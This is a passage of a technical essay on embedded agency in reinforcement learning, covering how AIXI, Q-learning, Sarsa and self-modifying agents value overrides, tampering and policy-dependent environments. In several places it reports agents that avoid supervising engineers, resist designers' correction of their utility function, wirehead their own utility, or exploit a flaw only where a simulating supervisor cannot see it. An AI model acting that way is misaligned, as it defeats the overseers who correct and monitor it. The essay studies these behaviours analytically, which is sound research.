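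AIXI is unlikely to become a fatalist and conclude that its choices never matter, even though physics determines what the arm does whether or not anyone interferes. AIXI is too hard to compute for any hypothesis in its class to predict its choices exactly. When nobody interferes, AIXI's recomputed choice matches the arm's movement every time. A hypothesis in which the choice moves the arm will then be more accurate than one that predicts the movement from the processor's physics.

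*The Problem with AIXI* takes the opposite view of what such experience can teach. It argues that even if AIXI could predict every reading from a sensor pointed at its own memory hardware, it would still assume that its future actions will follow from updating on its present memories. This is right about the ordinary extension. Hardened AIXI doesn't come to believe that its choices depend on its processor either, but to avoid the anvil it only has to believe that its choices would stop having any effect.

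The objection still applies to changes to memory, because the theorem covers only changes to actions. Hardened AIXI recomputes its choices from remembered percepts. If tampering changed those memories, it would recompute its past choices incorrectly and might attribute actions it had chosen to the environment.

Wyeth does not claim to have solved embeddedness. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and the approximation would improve with more computing power. After an upgrade, the machine might treat its earlier, worse choices as interference and conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces interference. He could not prove that this would happen, or that it wouldn't. Hardened AIXI also learns about its own physical nature only from disturbances to its actions, so it may never infer from seeing other computers that it is one. It also seems unable to draw conclusions from the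 fact that it exists as an observer.

The engineers' harmless tampering is also an override, so if it lowers AIXI's reward, the record that protects hardened AIXI from anvils also gives it a reason to keep away the engineers who supervise it. The same happens with Q-learning. Ordinary AIXI has no such reason, because it plans as though nobody will interfere.

### Changes the agent chooses to make

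The jammed arm and the electrode are things that happen to an agent, whereas *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* considers an agent that can choose to change itself. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. The utility function replaces the reward and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. The model covers both a robot that patches its own code at a terminal and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

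In this model, ordinary learning does not count as a change to the agent. A Q-learning agent updates its table after every step, but it still follows one fixed rule that maps its whole history to its next action.

The agent's beliefs about the world are simply given here, so no question arises about what to record. What remains is how to value an action. Let u be the agent's present utility function and π the policy whose value it is working out, and let u′ and π′ be the ones the action would install. The paper compares three value functions, where V stands for the value of everything after the next step:

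- hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′ + γ × V(π)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u + γ × V(π)]
- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u + γ × V(π′)]

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that the policy it is evaluating will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes account of the policy that will actually choose its actions.

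For the hedonistic agent, the paper proves that the optimal policy is to install a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score. With γ = 0.9, this achieves the highest possible total, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whatever the agent then does in the world. The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. The program then has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving the score.

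Changes to the ignorant agent make no difference to its calculations. Two policies that do the same things in the world but install different successors have exactly the same ignorant value. The agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and it may install a disastrous policy when breaking a tie.

The realistic agent is safe in the sense that, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function along the history that actually occurs. Installing a successor that would choose badly after some possible percept has lower expected value than installing one that would choose well, because the agent's beliefs give every percept a nonzero probability. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its changes to itself will do, and that neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends directly on those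 changes. It doesn't restrict how a later policy would behave after histories that never occur.

At the junction, we can treat Shortcut as an action that installs a policy of idling nine times in ten. This departs slightly from the model, whose policies are deterministic. The ignorant value of Shortcut is 11 and the realistic value is 2.9. The hedonistic value is also 11, because the jammed arm doesn't change the utility function.

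This kind of safety has drawbacks. The realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong utility function. If it is supposed to learn what people want through gradual changes to its utility function, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove its own random exploration, because exploring lowers its expected utility.

The safety result is also fragile. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent fall short of perfect rationality. Suppose the agent accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best. A loss that begins at step t is discounted by γᵗ⁻¹ at step 1, so the agent may accept a change that will later lose it as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this potential loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step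 23, about 1 at step 45, and 10 by step 67, which is all the value the agent could have obtained.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor can lose value, but the possible loss doesn't grow with time. With the same ε and γ, a slightly wrong utility function reduces value by at most about 0.2. So under a realistic value function, these errors do less harm than small errors in choosing actions.

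The ignorant agent's indifference can even be useful, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function, and standing on certain tiles lets the agent alter it. An ordinary agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will observe, sets the reward for both objects to its maximum and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The ignorant agent, which plans as if it will control all its later actions, doesn't try to avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it collects diamonds.

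The same paper suggests that some versions of Sarsa may naturally be of the realistic type, while off-policy learners such as Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to themselves. Q-learning ignores overrides only when its record holds the actions actually executed.

### The two choices together

An agent's designer must therefore choose which action to record and whose later actions to assume when calculating an action's value. There are two options for the first choice and three for the second, which makes six combinations. The agents discussed so far cover five of them.

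The sixth would store values for intended actions but look up the executed action when valuing the next step. A programmer could build it by accident, by taking the first action from the command log and the second from the motor. In D, the jams have already lowered the entry for Work to 1. The agent then looks up that entry only one time in ten and otherwise looks up Idle, which is worth 0, so it counts the override twice and values the room at 0.1 and Shortcut at 2.09. It still correctly takes Detour. But if the jam probability were 15 percent, it would value Shortcut at about 8.5 and take Detour for 9, when Shortcut is really worth 9.65.

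| Action in the record | Later action assumed | Agents | Value of Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| executed | best | AIXI, reflective AIXI, joint AIXI, embedded best response, two-step planner, Q-learning | 11 |
| executed | intended | Sarsa with intended next action, ignorant and hedonistic agents | 11 |
| executed | executed | Sarsa with executed next action, Self-AIXI, one-step planner, realistic agent | 2.9 |
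| intended | best | Q-learning with intended actions recorded, hardened AIXI | 2.9 |
| intended | intended | Sarsa with intended actions recorded | 2.9 |
| intended | executed | none so far | 2.09 |

Evolution strategies have no place in the table because they keep no record of single actions.

Most of the rows include both Bayesian and model-free agents, so that distinction does not separate 11 from 2.9. Meulemans and colleagues call a Bayesian agent "decoupled" if its prior covers only the environment and "embedded" if its prior also covers its own policy, but this distinction does not separate them either. Joint AIXI is embedded and gets 11, while hardened AIXI is decoupled and gets 2.9.

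The agents that get 2.9 also differ in how far they trust themselves. Self-AIXI could take Shortcut merely because it doubted that it would choose Work in room C. Wyeth suspects an inherent tradeoff between avoiding such doubts and allowing for interference. Hardened AIXI seems to escape this tradeoff at the junction. It assumes that it will choose well in both rooms, and it has learned that its choice in room D usually has no effect. To do this, it must work out exactly what it would have chosen at every earlier step, which no approximation of AIXI can guarantee.

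## When the change depends on the policy being learned

The arm in room D jams nine times in ten whatever the agent's policy is. In practice, many overrides depend on the policy. A supervisor may read a robot's program before letting it work, and human drivers may learn how a self-driving car behaves and take advantage of it. When a learner improves its policy in such a world, the world changes too, and the new policy may no longer be an improvement. Sarsa with executed actions can then have two solutions, or none. It had two when the arm jammed in D only under a policy of taking Detour.

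### An override that leaves no solution

Langlois and Everitt prove this with a world that has one state and three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action 2 gives −2 and also ends it. Action 3 gives 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9. The override occurs only if the policy selects action 3 with probability exactly 1, in which case the agent's body carries out action 2 instead.

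A solution is a policy that takes only the actions with the highest values, where the values are the true ones for an agent with that policy. Action 2 is always worth less than action 1, so a solution can't include it. Let α be the probability of action 3, which leaves 1 − α for action 1. If α is less than 1, there is no override, and the value x of action 3 satisfies

x = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − α) × 2 + α × x]

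which gives x = 2 + 0.8/(1 − 0.9α). This is 2.8 when α is 0 and approaches 10 as α approaches 1. It is always more than the 2 that action 1 is worth, so the policy ought to select action 3 every time. But if it does, the override begins, and the value of action 3 falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Action 1 is now better, so the policy ought to select action 1 every time, which ends the override and brings action 3 back to 2.8.

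Sarsa with executed actions therefore has no policy to settle on, because no policy is greedy with respect to its own values. An actual learner never selects action 3 with certainty while it still explores, so the override never happens. As exploration fades, its entry for action 3 climbs towards 10, and its policy approaches always selecting action 3, the one policy for which that value is badly wrong. If exploration then stopped, the agent would collect −2 in every episode, and the entry would stay near 10 because its body would no longer execute action 3.

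The equations for Q-learning and Sarsa with intended actions leave out the override, so both algorithms assign action 3 a value of 10. They select it every time and receive −2. Only a learner designed to estimate its values correctly can have equations with no solution.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learning in worlds where rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But if the car always drives carefully and people find out, they start to cut it off, and much of the advantage disappears.

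The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The boxes are already filled when the agent chooses.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the probability p with which the policy takes only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box therefore yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Whatever the policy is, taking both boxes is better by 5. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

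p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of a learner meeting two conditions converges, it converges to a policy that is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The first condition is that, in the limit, the learner takes only the actions with the highest values. The second is that if its policy converges, its values become accurate for that policy. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner's values would be higher for that action, and it would switch. Q-learning and Sarsa satisfy the second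 condition if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates, and face a world that responds continuously, meaning that a small change in the policy has only a small effect. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can therefore converge only to the policy that earns 5. It then values taking both boxes at 5 and taking one at 0, and both figures are accurate for an agent with its policy.

A learner that eventually stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Every policy without randomness meets this condition, including always taking one box, so a learner could end up at that better policy by stopping exploration early.

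### When learning does not settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when the world responds continuously. In Langlois and Everitt's example, the override begins abruptly when α reaches 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it.

In the junction example, suppose the probability p that the arm jams in D now equals the probability that the agent's policy takes Shortcut. This might happen if a supervisor spends more time in D the more often the robot goes there. Shortcut is then worth 2 + 9 × (1 − p) = 11 − 9p, and Detour is still worth 9.

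| Probability of Shortcut | Value of Shortcut | Value of Detour | Average return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/9 | 10 | 9 | 9.11 |
| 2/9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The only ratifiable policy takes Shortcut with probability 2/9, at which the two actions are equally good. It earns no more than always taking Detour. The best policy takes Shortcut with probability 1/9, but it isn't ratifiable, because Shortcut is then worth more than Detour, so the agent has a reason to take it more often.

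An ε-greedy learner with accurate values can't even reach the ratifiable policy. Except when exploring, it takes whichever action has the higher value, so as exploration fades, its probability of taking Shortcut is always close to 0 or 1. When that probability is near 0, its occasional trips through D return about 11, so it switches to Shortcut. Trips through D then return about 2, and it switches back. If each value is an average of all past returns, a trip that returns 2 falls 7 short of Detour's 9, and the learner needs three or four exploratory trips returning about 11 to make up the shortfall. Periods on Shortcut therefore become rarer as exploration does. The learner's policy never converges, but it takes Detour on nearly every trip, and its average return approaches 9.

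Q-learning with executed actions does converge. It values Shortcut at 11 whatever its policy, so it takes Shortcut every time, the arm always jams, and it receives 2. This policy is not ratifiable, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, because Q-learning's values are not accurate here.

Choosing actions differently sometimes helps. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher-valued actions, and gradually sharpens this preference. Bell and colleagues found that softmax learners converged reliably, if the sharpening was slow enough, in a problem where the only ratifiable policy chooses between two cities with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. But they also constructed a problem where the only ratifiable policy chooses each of three actions with equal probability. A softmax learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again, and they prove that the learner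 almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues' most natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does, where a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −10. In simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled among the three moves in longer and longer periods, so even the overall frequency of each move did not seem to settle. They conjecture that the cycling continues forever but have not proved it.

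Research on *performative reinforcement learning* treats the same difficulty as an engineering problem. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from using it, a condition close to ratifiability. They show that repeatedly optimizing the policy and letting the environment respond leads to a stable policy, under certain conditions on how the environment responds. At the junction, however, this procedure would alternate between always taking Shortcut and always taking Detour.

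*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes those conditions by letting the agent draw a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. In any environment, even one that reacts abruptly to changes in policy, some mixture comes as close as desired to a weak kind of stability that gives little weight to improvements in states the agent rarely visits. If improvements in all states count fully, then in some environments every mixture leaves room for improvement.

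### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander and colleagues, whose "reality check" agent compares its record with its own policy, study environments that can run a copy of the agent. These *extended environments* can base a reward on what the agent would do in a situation that has not occurred, even one that could occur only if the agent did something it never does. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment can therefore receive different rewards in an extended one.

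In one of these environments, the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing the button gives a reward of 1, and not pushing it gives −1. In a room without a button, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were one, and gives −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not, whatever the agent actually does. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per step, while one that never pushes averages 0.5.

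In a room with a button, pushing is better by 2 under any policy, so a ratifiable policy must always push. Alexander and colleagues ran standard learners for 100,000 steps, and their Q-learning agent averaged −0.449, close to the score of an agent that always pushes. DQN, which uses Q-learning with a neural network, averaged −0.467. Bell and colleagues' theorem does not cover A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly, but both also had negative averages, −0.498 and −0.242.

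Small details of how the environment responds to an agent can reverse what the agent learns. In an early version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues report that standard learners quickly learned to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The apparent conflict with Bell and colleagues comes from a difference in the predictors. Alexander and colleagues' predictor is a copy of the agent with identical training. If it also uses the same random numbers, it makes the same exploratory choices, so the opaque box is empty every time the agent tries taking both boxes. Taking one box then always yields $1,000,000 and taking both always yields $1,000, which any learner can discover. Bell and colleagues' predictor uses only the probabilities of the agent's choices, so it can fail to predict an exploratory choice.

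The early version also reports average scores on 25 extended environments. Each environment was run twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings scores 0.

| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| First action not yet punished | 0.757 | 0.715 |

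An agent with the reality check repeats one fixed action in any history it could not have produced. This makes environments that depend on what the agent would do in such histories easier to predict. The check improved all four standard learners this way, without making them understand the simulations any better. It can't help with the button, because a room with a button is possible. Alexander and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of self-reflection, but the highest score went to an agent that simply takes the first action it has not yet seen punished. They acknowledge that this shows how unsophisticated the environments are.

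### A missing hypothesis and a missing fixed point

For a Bayesian agent, dependence on the policy causes trouble earlier, in the hypothesis class. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that no practical hypothesis class can exactly describe a world that contains the agent and others who anticipate it, so guarantees that require a grain of truth don't apply. AIXI, for example, has no hypothesis in which a supervisor reads its policy. A model-free learner has no hypothesis class, so it avoids this problem, but it may lack a *fixed point*, a policy that its own learning would leave unchanged. If it has one, that policy may be poor.

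These are arguably the same problem. The grain of truth problem is a search for a fixed point, a hypothesis class that contains its own best replies. Reflective oracles solve it by sometimes answering at random, much as the ratifiable policy at the junction exists only because the agent may choose at random. Stable beliefs can also be poor. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes work by Oesterheld and colleagues on forecasts that influence what they predict. A forecast that makes itself true usually exists, but it can score arbitrarily badly. If announcing any probability of a bank run produced exactly that probability, an announcement of 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would give depositors almost no information.

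However, correcting the agent's hypotheses doesn't change the fixed point. Suppose an agent knows everything about Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, including how the predictor works. If it compares actions while holding its policy fixed, it still finds that taking both boxes is better by 5, so it takes both and gets a payoff of 5.

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that compares whole policies instead of actions. In their version, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. Because it compares policies, the agent chooses optimally, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent. The agent is also designed to guard against the worst case when it can't assign probabilities, but that plays no role here, because it knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and has nothing to learn.

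### Searching over whole policies

Policy search on total reward, as in evolution strategies, is a further test because it uses neither hypotheses about the world nor values for actions. It would find the policy that earns 10 in Newcomb's problem and the one that earns 9.11 at the altered junction. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proves that a related method, which estimates from trials how the total return changes with the policy, reaches the best policy under a condition on how strongly the environment reacts.

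Langlois and Everitt tested this with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that makes an action less likely to be carried out the more the policy favours it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the action worth 1, so it was almost never carried out, and they averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy mostly selected the action worth −1 and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, so adjusting a policy directly, instead of learning a table of values, is not enough to do well here. REINFORCE still relies on the rewards that follow individual actions.

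Even policy search has no best policy to find in the world with no solution. If the policy selects action 3 with probability α and action 1 otherwise, its return is (2 − α)/(1 − 0.9α) for α below 1. This is 2 when α is 0 and 9.27 when α is 0.99, and it approaches 10 as α approaches 1, but the return drops to −2 when α is exactly 1. Any policy with α below 1 can therefore be improved by using a slightly larger α that is still below 1. This is a much milder problem than having no fixed point, since a search can get as close to 10 as its designer likes.

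The missing hypothesis and the missing fixed point both arise because the world depends on the agent's policy, but they are separate problems. An agent can have the right hypothesis and still end up at a poor fixed point, and policy search can do well without a hypothesis.

Doing well by this measure can be undesirable, as an experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows. The agent chooses between a practice task and a real one, and can exploit a flaw in either for 1 extra point. A supervisor simulates the agent in the practice task. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, but the supervisor nearly always stopped it. Sarsa with executed actions retreated to the practice task. The evolution strategy scored highest by exploiting the flaw only in the real task. That policy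 isn't ratifiable, because an agent in the practice task would gain 1 point by exploiting the flaw there too. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable, since its failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Policy search also avoids the need for a fixed point only if the world reacts separately to each policy the search tries. Mandal explicitly assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for the episode, not to the mixture. Other drivers don't react this way, since they respond to a car's reputation rather than to the style it is trying out today. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the average of all the policies in the search. If that average takes one box with probability m, a candidate that does so with probability p earns 10m + 5 × (1 − p). Candidates that take both boxes more often then score higher in every round, so the search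 moves towards always taking both and ends up earning 5, as Q-learning does.

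## What a model-free learner assumes without stating it

A model-free learner can depend on assumptions about the world even though it has no hypotheses about it. Because it has none, it can't hold the mistaken hypothesis that it stands outside the world, which is why learning without a model looks like a way around the Cartesian assumption. But every learner so far has depended on the example's guarantee that it would pass through the junction as often as it needed to, starting each time from the same place with its memory intact.

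### Which action earned the reward

*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) argues that model-free learning requires models. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. Suppose an agent takes the decisive action at step 12 and receives the reward at step 32. The reward doesn't show which earlier actions produced it, or what the agent would have received if it had acted differently.

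Learning to predict is easier than learning to act from rewards. A forecaster who gave rain a 30 percent chance and then sees rain knows which forecast to correct and in which direction, while an agent that receives a reward of 2 doesn't even know whether 2 is good. Demski calls this difference the "gradient gap". A gradient here is a direction in which a small change to the strategy is more likely than not to improve it.

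A learner with a model can use it to work out which actions led to which rewards. For example, a company whose profits fall can check whether sales dropped or costs rose, trace the cause to one part of the business, and make allowances for a recession. A learner without a model needs another way to connect rewards with actions, usually dividing experience into episodes. This assumes that the rewards in one episode don't depend on the actions in another. That is true of separate games of chess, but what an animal does one day can affect its rewards on the next. Engineers who have a simulator can also run the same policy thousands of times. Demski regards that as cheating, because the simulator is a model of the environment even if the learner doesn't contain one.

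This use of "model" is broad, since it covers any strong assumption about which rewards belong to which actions. The learner needs such an assumption even if "model" is the wrong word for it.

### What takes the model's place

Q-learning doesn't need episodes, because the entry for the next state stands in for all the later rewards. It assumes instead that the agent can observe everything relevant about its state. Suppose the robot at the junction uses Q-learning and records its commands, which earlier led it to value Shortcut at 2.9 and take Detour. If the lights are now off, rooms C and D look the same. The table then has only one entry for Work in a dark room, and both Shortcut and Detour lead there. Whatever that entry's value, Shortcut is worth 2 more than Detour because of its immediate reward. The robot takes Shortcut every time and averages 2.9 instead of 9. Its update rule and its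 record are the same as before, so it had stayed out of D because its sensor could tell the rooms apart.

An *actor-critic* learner has two parts. The critic estimates the return the agent can expect from each situation. The actor is the policy, and it becomes more likely to repeat an action when the result is better than the critic's estimate. Suppose the robot has nearly always taken Detour, so the critic's estimate for the junction is 9, and the robot has been in D often enough for the critic's estimate there to be 1. For a trip through D, the result minus the critic's estimate is then 2 + 0.9 × 1 − 9 = −6.1, so the actor becomes less likely to take Shortcut.

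Demski points out that the critic is still learning to predict, although only one number. That number can be wrong. If the robot has never been in D and the critic's estimate for it is 10, perhaps because D looks like C, the same trip counts as 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = +2 and makes Shortcut more likely. So the robot's first response to D depends on a prediction it has had no chance to test.

*Policy gradient* methods can do without a critic. The simplest, REINFORCE, credits each reward to all the actions that came before it and makes them more likely in proportion to the reward. Demski compares this to a company that has earned $100,000 and can't tell whether its chief executive deserves the credit, so it pays out a share anyway. At the junction, a trip on which the arm jams returns 2, which still makes Shortcut slightly more likely. The one trip in ten that returns 11 strengthens Shortcut more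 than a trip that returns 9 strengthens Detour. The average returns, 2.9 for Shortcut and 9 for Detour, determine which action the agent ends up favoring only over many trips.

The agent therefore has to face the same choice repeatedly. Roughly, an environment is *ergodic* if it keeps returning to the same situations whatever the agent did earlier. Demski suspects that policy gradients depend on this property, and adds that even if the real world has it, the universe might end before the averages settled.

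*Optimal Direct Policy Search* (Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, 2011) assumes that some program computes the best policy, turning histories into actions, whereas AIXI assumes that some program computes the environment. This allows the environment to be truly random and ensures that a computer can run every candidate policy. The algorithm keeps increasing the number of programs it tries, the number of trials, and the time each program gets, while the share of trials it spends on the best program found so far approaches 1. Demski calls this "incredibly dumb" next to AIXI. It works only if the effects of the agent's past actions on the environment eventually fade, so that each program gets a fair trial.

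Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's search is more dangerous than AIXI for an embedded agent. The anvil argument was weak because AIXI drops the anvil only if it predicts more reward for doing so. The search tries every program without first predicting its reward, so if one of them drops an anvil on the computer, the search will eventually run it.

Demski thinks more highly of an agent Schmidhuber designed that chooses when to evaluate its policy. At each evaluation, the agent compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent average is lower. This method requires neither episodes nor an ergodic environment, but it fails if rewards fall steadily, because the recent average is then always lower and the agent undoes everything it learns. For example, a robot whose joints slowly wear out might get less reward over time however well it adapted,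 so it would keep discarding its adaptations.

### REINFORCE without episodes

Demski's boldest claim was that learning to act always requires a separate part that learns to predict. A commenter on the essay offered REINFORCE as a counterexample, since no part of it predicts anything. It can run without episodes if each reward adjusts the probabilities of all the actions so far, with smaller adjustments for older actions. It would still learn this way, though it would probably need more data than an actor-critic.

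Demski first replied that the shrinking adjustments are a fixed and rather poor model, in which actions mostly affect the rewards that follow soon after. For example, if a punishment is coming whatever the agent does, REINFORCE will make whatever the agent did just before it less likely. But these mistakes should average out in the long run, since the same actions will also be reinforced by rewards they didn't cause. The adjustments can also be read as discounting, which describes how much the agent cares about later rewards, not what causes them. Demski conceded that REINFORCE was a plausible counterexample, but suggested that it might still depend on ergodicity.

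A learner that works without predictions probably still needs repetition. Its mistakes average out only if the agent keeps running and keeps learning by the same rule, and a self-change can end either.

### Changes that leave no data

Suppose the arm never jams in D, but one trip in ten destroys the robot before it can record anything. Every trip the robot records returns 11, so Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa will value Shortcut at 11 and rank it above Detour. On average, the robot completes nine trips before it is destroyed, for a total return of 99. A robot that always took Detour would pass that total in its twelfth episode and continue to collect returns.

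Sarsa with executed actions avoided D in the original example because each jam left a record. Here the fatal trips leave none, so Sarsa does no better than Q-learning. AIXI also learns only from the accidents it survives, but it can start with a hypothesis that D is deadly and keep that hypothesis by avoiding D. A low starting value for Shortcut is the closest equivalent in a table, but with a learning rate of 1/n the first completed trip replaces that value entirely.

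In practice, the missing record usually comes from outside the agent. The textbook agent that steps off a cliff can learn from the fall because the simulator applies a penalty and provides a new agent. Evolution can learn from deaths in much the same way. Demski treats evolution as a real case of learning to act without a model, since reproductive success is the feedback. But an animal can't use that feedback to learn within its own lifetime.

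A self-change can also stop an agent from learning while the agent keeps running. If entering D set the robot's learning rate to zero, its entry for Shortcut would never change again. If that entry were higher than Detour's, the robot would keep taking Shortcut however often its arm jammed.

### Environments that rewrite the learner

In *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, Miles (2021) built small environments in which standard learning methods fail for this kind of reason. These environments can change the agent's sensors, available actions or learning algorithm, and there are no resets between episodes to undo the change.

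One of these worlds is a ten-by-ten grid with whisky in it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to its starting cell. Drinking the whisky permanently raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9. In the original gridworld, the effect wore off when the episode ended. Q-learning failed to avoid the whisky over 20,000 steps, and Miles argues that this was inevitable. Sarsa avoided the whisky in the original gridworld but would probably do no better than Q-learning here. The exploration rate rises only once, so the agent has a single experience to learn from, and afterwards it acts mostly at random whether or not it goes near the whisky again.

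Miles then added a cell of "java" that lowers the exploration rate to 0.05, and reports that Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. Q-learning's target gives no value to being sober, so a simpler explanation may be that a drunk agent wanders until it reaches the java, and can then follow its usual route to the goal. On either explanation, the agent recovered because the whisky had not changed its table. A further addition, "soap", erases the table, including anything the agent had learned about the soap, and Q-learning then failed to earn much reward.

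In Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, an agent that comes across something that would modify it creates a copy of itself, lets the copy undergo the change and watches the copy's rewards for 1,000 steps. The agent accepts the change only if the copy's average reward is higher than its own was before. This lets the agent learn from another agent's experience about a change that might have destroyed its own data. In the grid, just-copy-it learned to avoid the soap and usually avoided the whisky.

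Miles also tried a simulated computer, where the agent earns reward by sorting files. Three of the files are programs that alter any agent that runs them. One provides a better sorting method, another removes the agent's ability to sort, and the third erases its table. A Q-learning agent that could run programs lost its ability to sort and earned nothing. One that couldn't run them did reasonably well with the sorting method it had. The agent with just-copy-it ran the useful program and avoided the other two.

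To do this, just-copy-it needs a way to copy itself and sensors that mark which events would modify it. The sensors don't show whether a modification is good or bad, but they let the agent distinguish changes to itself from changes to the rest of the world, which no learner at the junction could do. The test can also mislead the agent. In one run the copy happened to earn more after drinking, so the agent drank too. In another experiment the agent kept refusing a camera that would have let it see further, because the larger table the camera required couldn't settle within the trial. Miles notes that the method would also miss a bomb with a long enough fuse, and would fail against soap that erased the memories of other agents.

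### Generalization as an unwritten prior

If an agent stores a separate value for each situation and action in a table, an action it has never tried keeps its starting value. A neural network computes values from the features of what it observes, so training in some rooms also changes the values it gives to rooms it has never seen.

Suppose engineers train a network on many versions of the junction. In the rooms where the arm jams, the floor is always wet and the door is always red, while the other rooms are dry and have green doors. The engineers then give the network a room with a wet floor and a green door. It will value the shortcut to this room at about 2.9 if it has learned to associate jams with water, and at about 11 if it has learned to associate them with red doors. Both associations fit the training data perfectly, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its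 starting weights and the order of the examples.

A Bayesian agent would have one hypothesis about water and another about doors. The data would not distinguish them, so its prior would decide. In the network, the way it generalizes decides instead, but nobody wrote that down, and engineers can discover it only by testing. Experience will soon correct a wrong value if the new room merely jams the arm, but if the room destroys the robot, no later experience can correct the value.

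The update target still matters because it determines which values the network can generalize. If the engineers used Sarsa with executed actions, the network has learned low values for shortcuts to some rooms and may extend them to new rooms that look similar. If they used Q-learning with executed actions, it has learned a value of 11 for every shortcut in training, whatever the room did to the arm, so it has no low values to extend.

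### What a capable agent's choices reveal

A network trained on many tasks might acquire something closer to a model of the world, even if nobody trained it to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this must happen if the agent becomes good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They define a world model as the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. They prove this by giving a method for working out these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

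The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose a robot at the junction will pursue any goal we set, and we treat its actions as commands, so that a jam is one possible outcome of Work. We ask it to make the arm work either at most k times or more than k times in its next 50 attempts to Work in D. Its first move must show which result it has chosen. A competent robot will choose the more likely one. If we repeat the question with increasing values of k, its first move will change at around k = 5, and 5/50 is 0.1, the true probability that the arm works.

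The precision of the estimate depends on how competent the agent is. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If p is the true probability, the error is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The question about 50 attempts has 101 sub-goals, one for the first move and two for each attempt. A perfect robot would therefore let us estimate the probability of 0.1 to within about 0.04, and one that succeeded only half as often as possible would let us estimate it to within 0.06.

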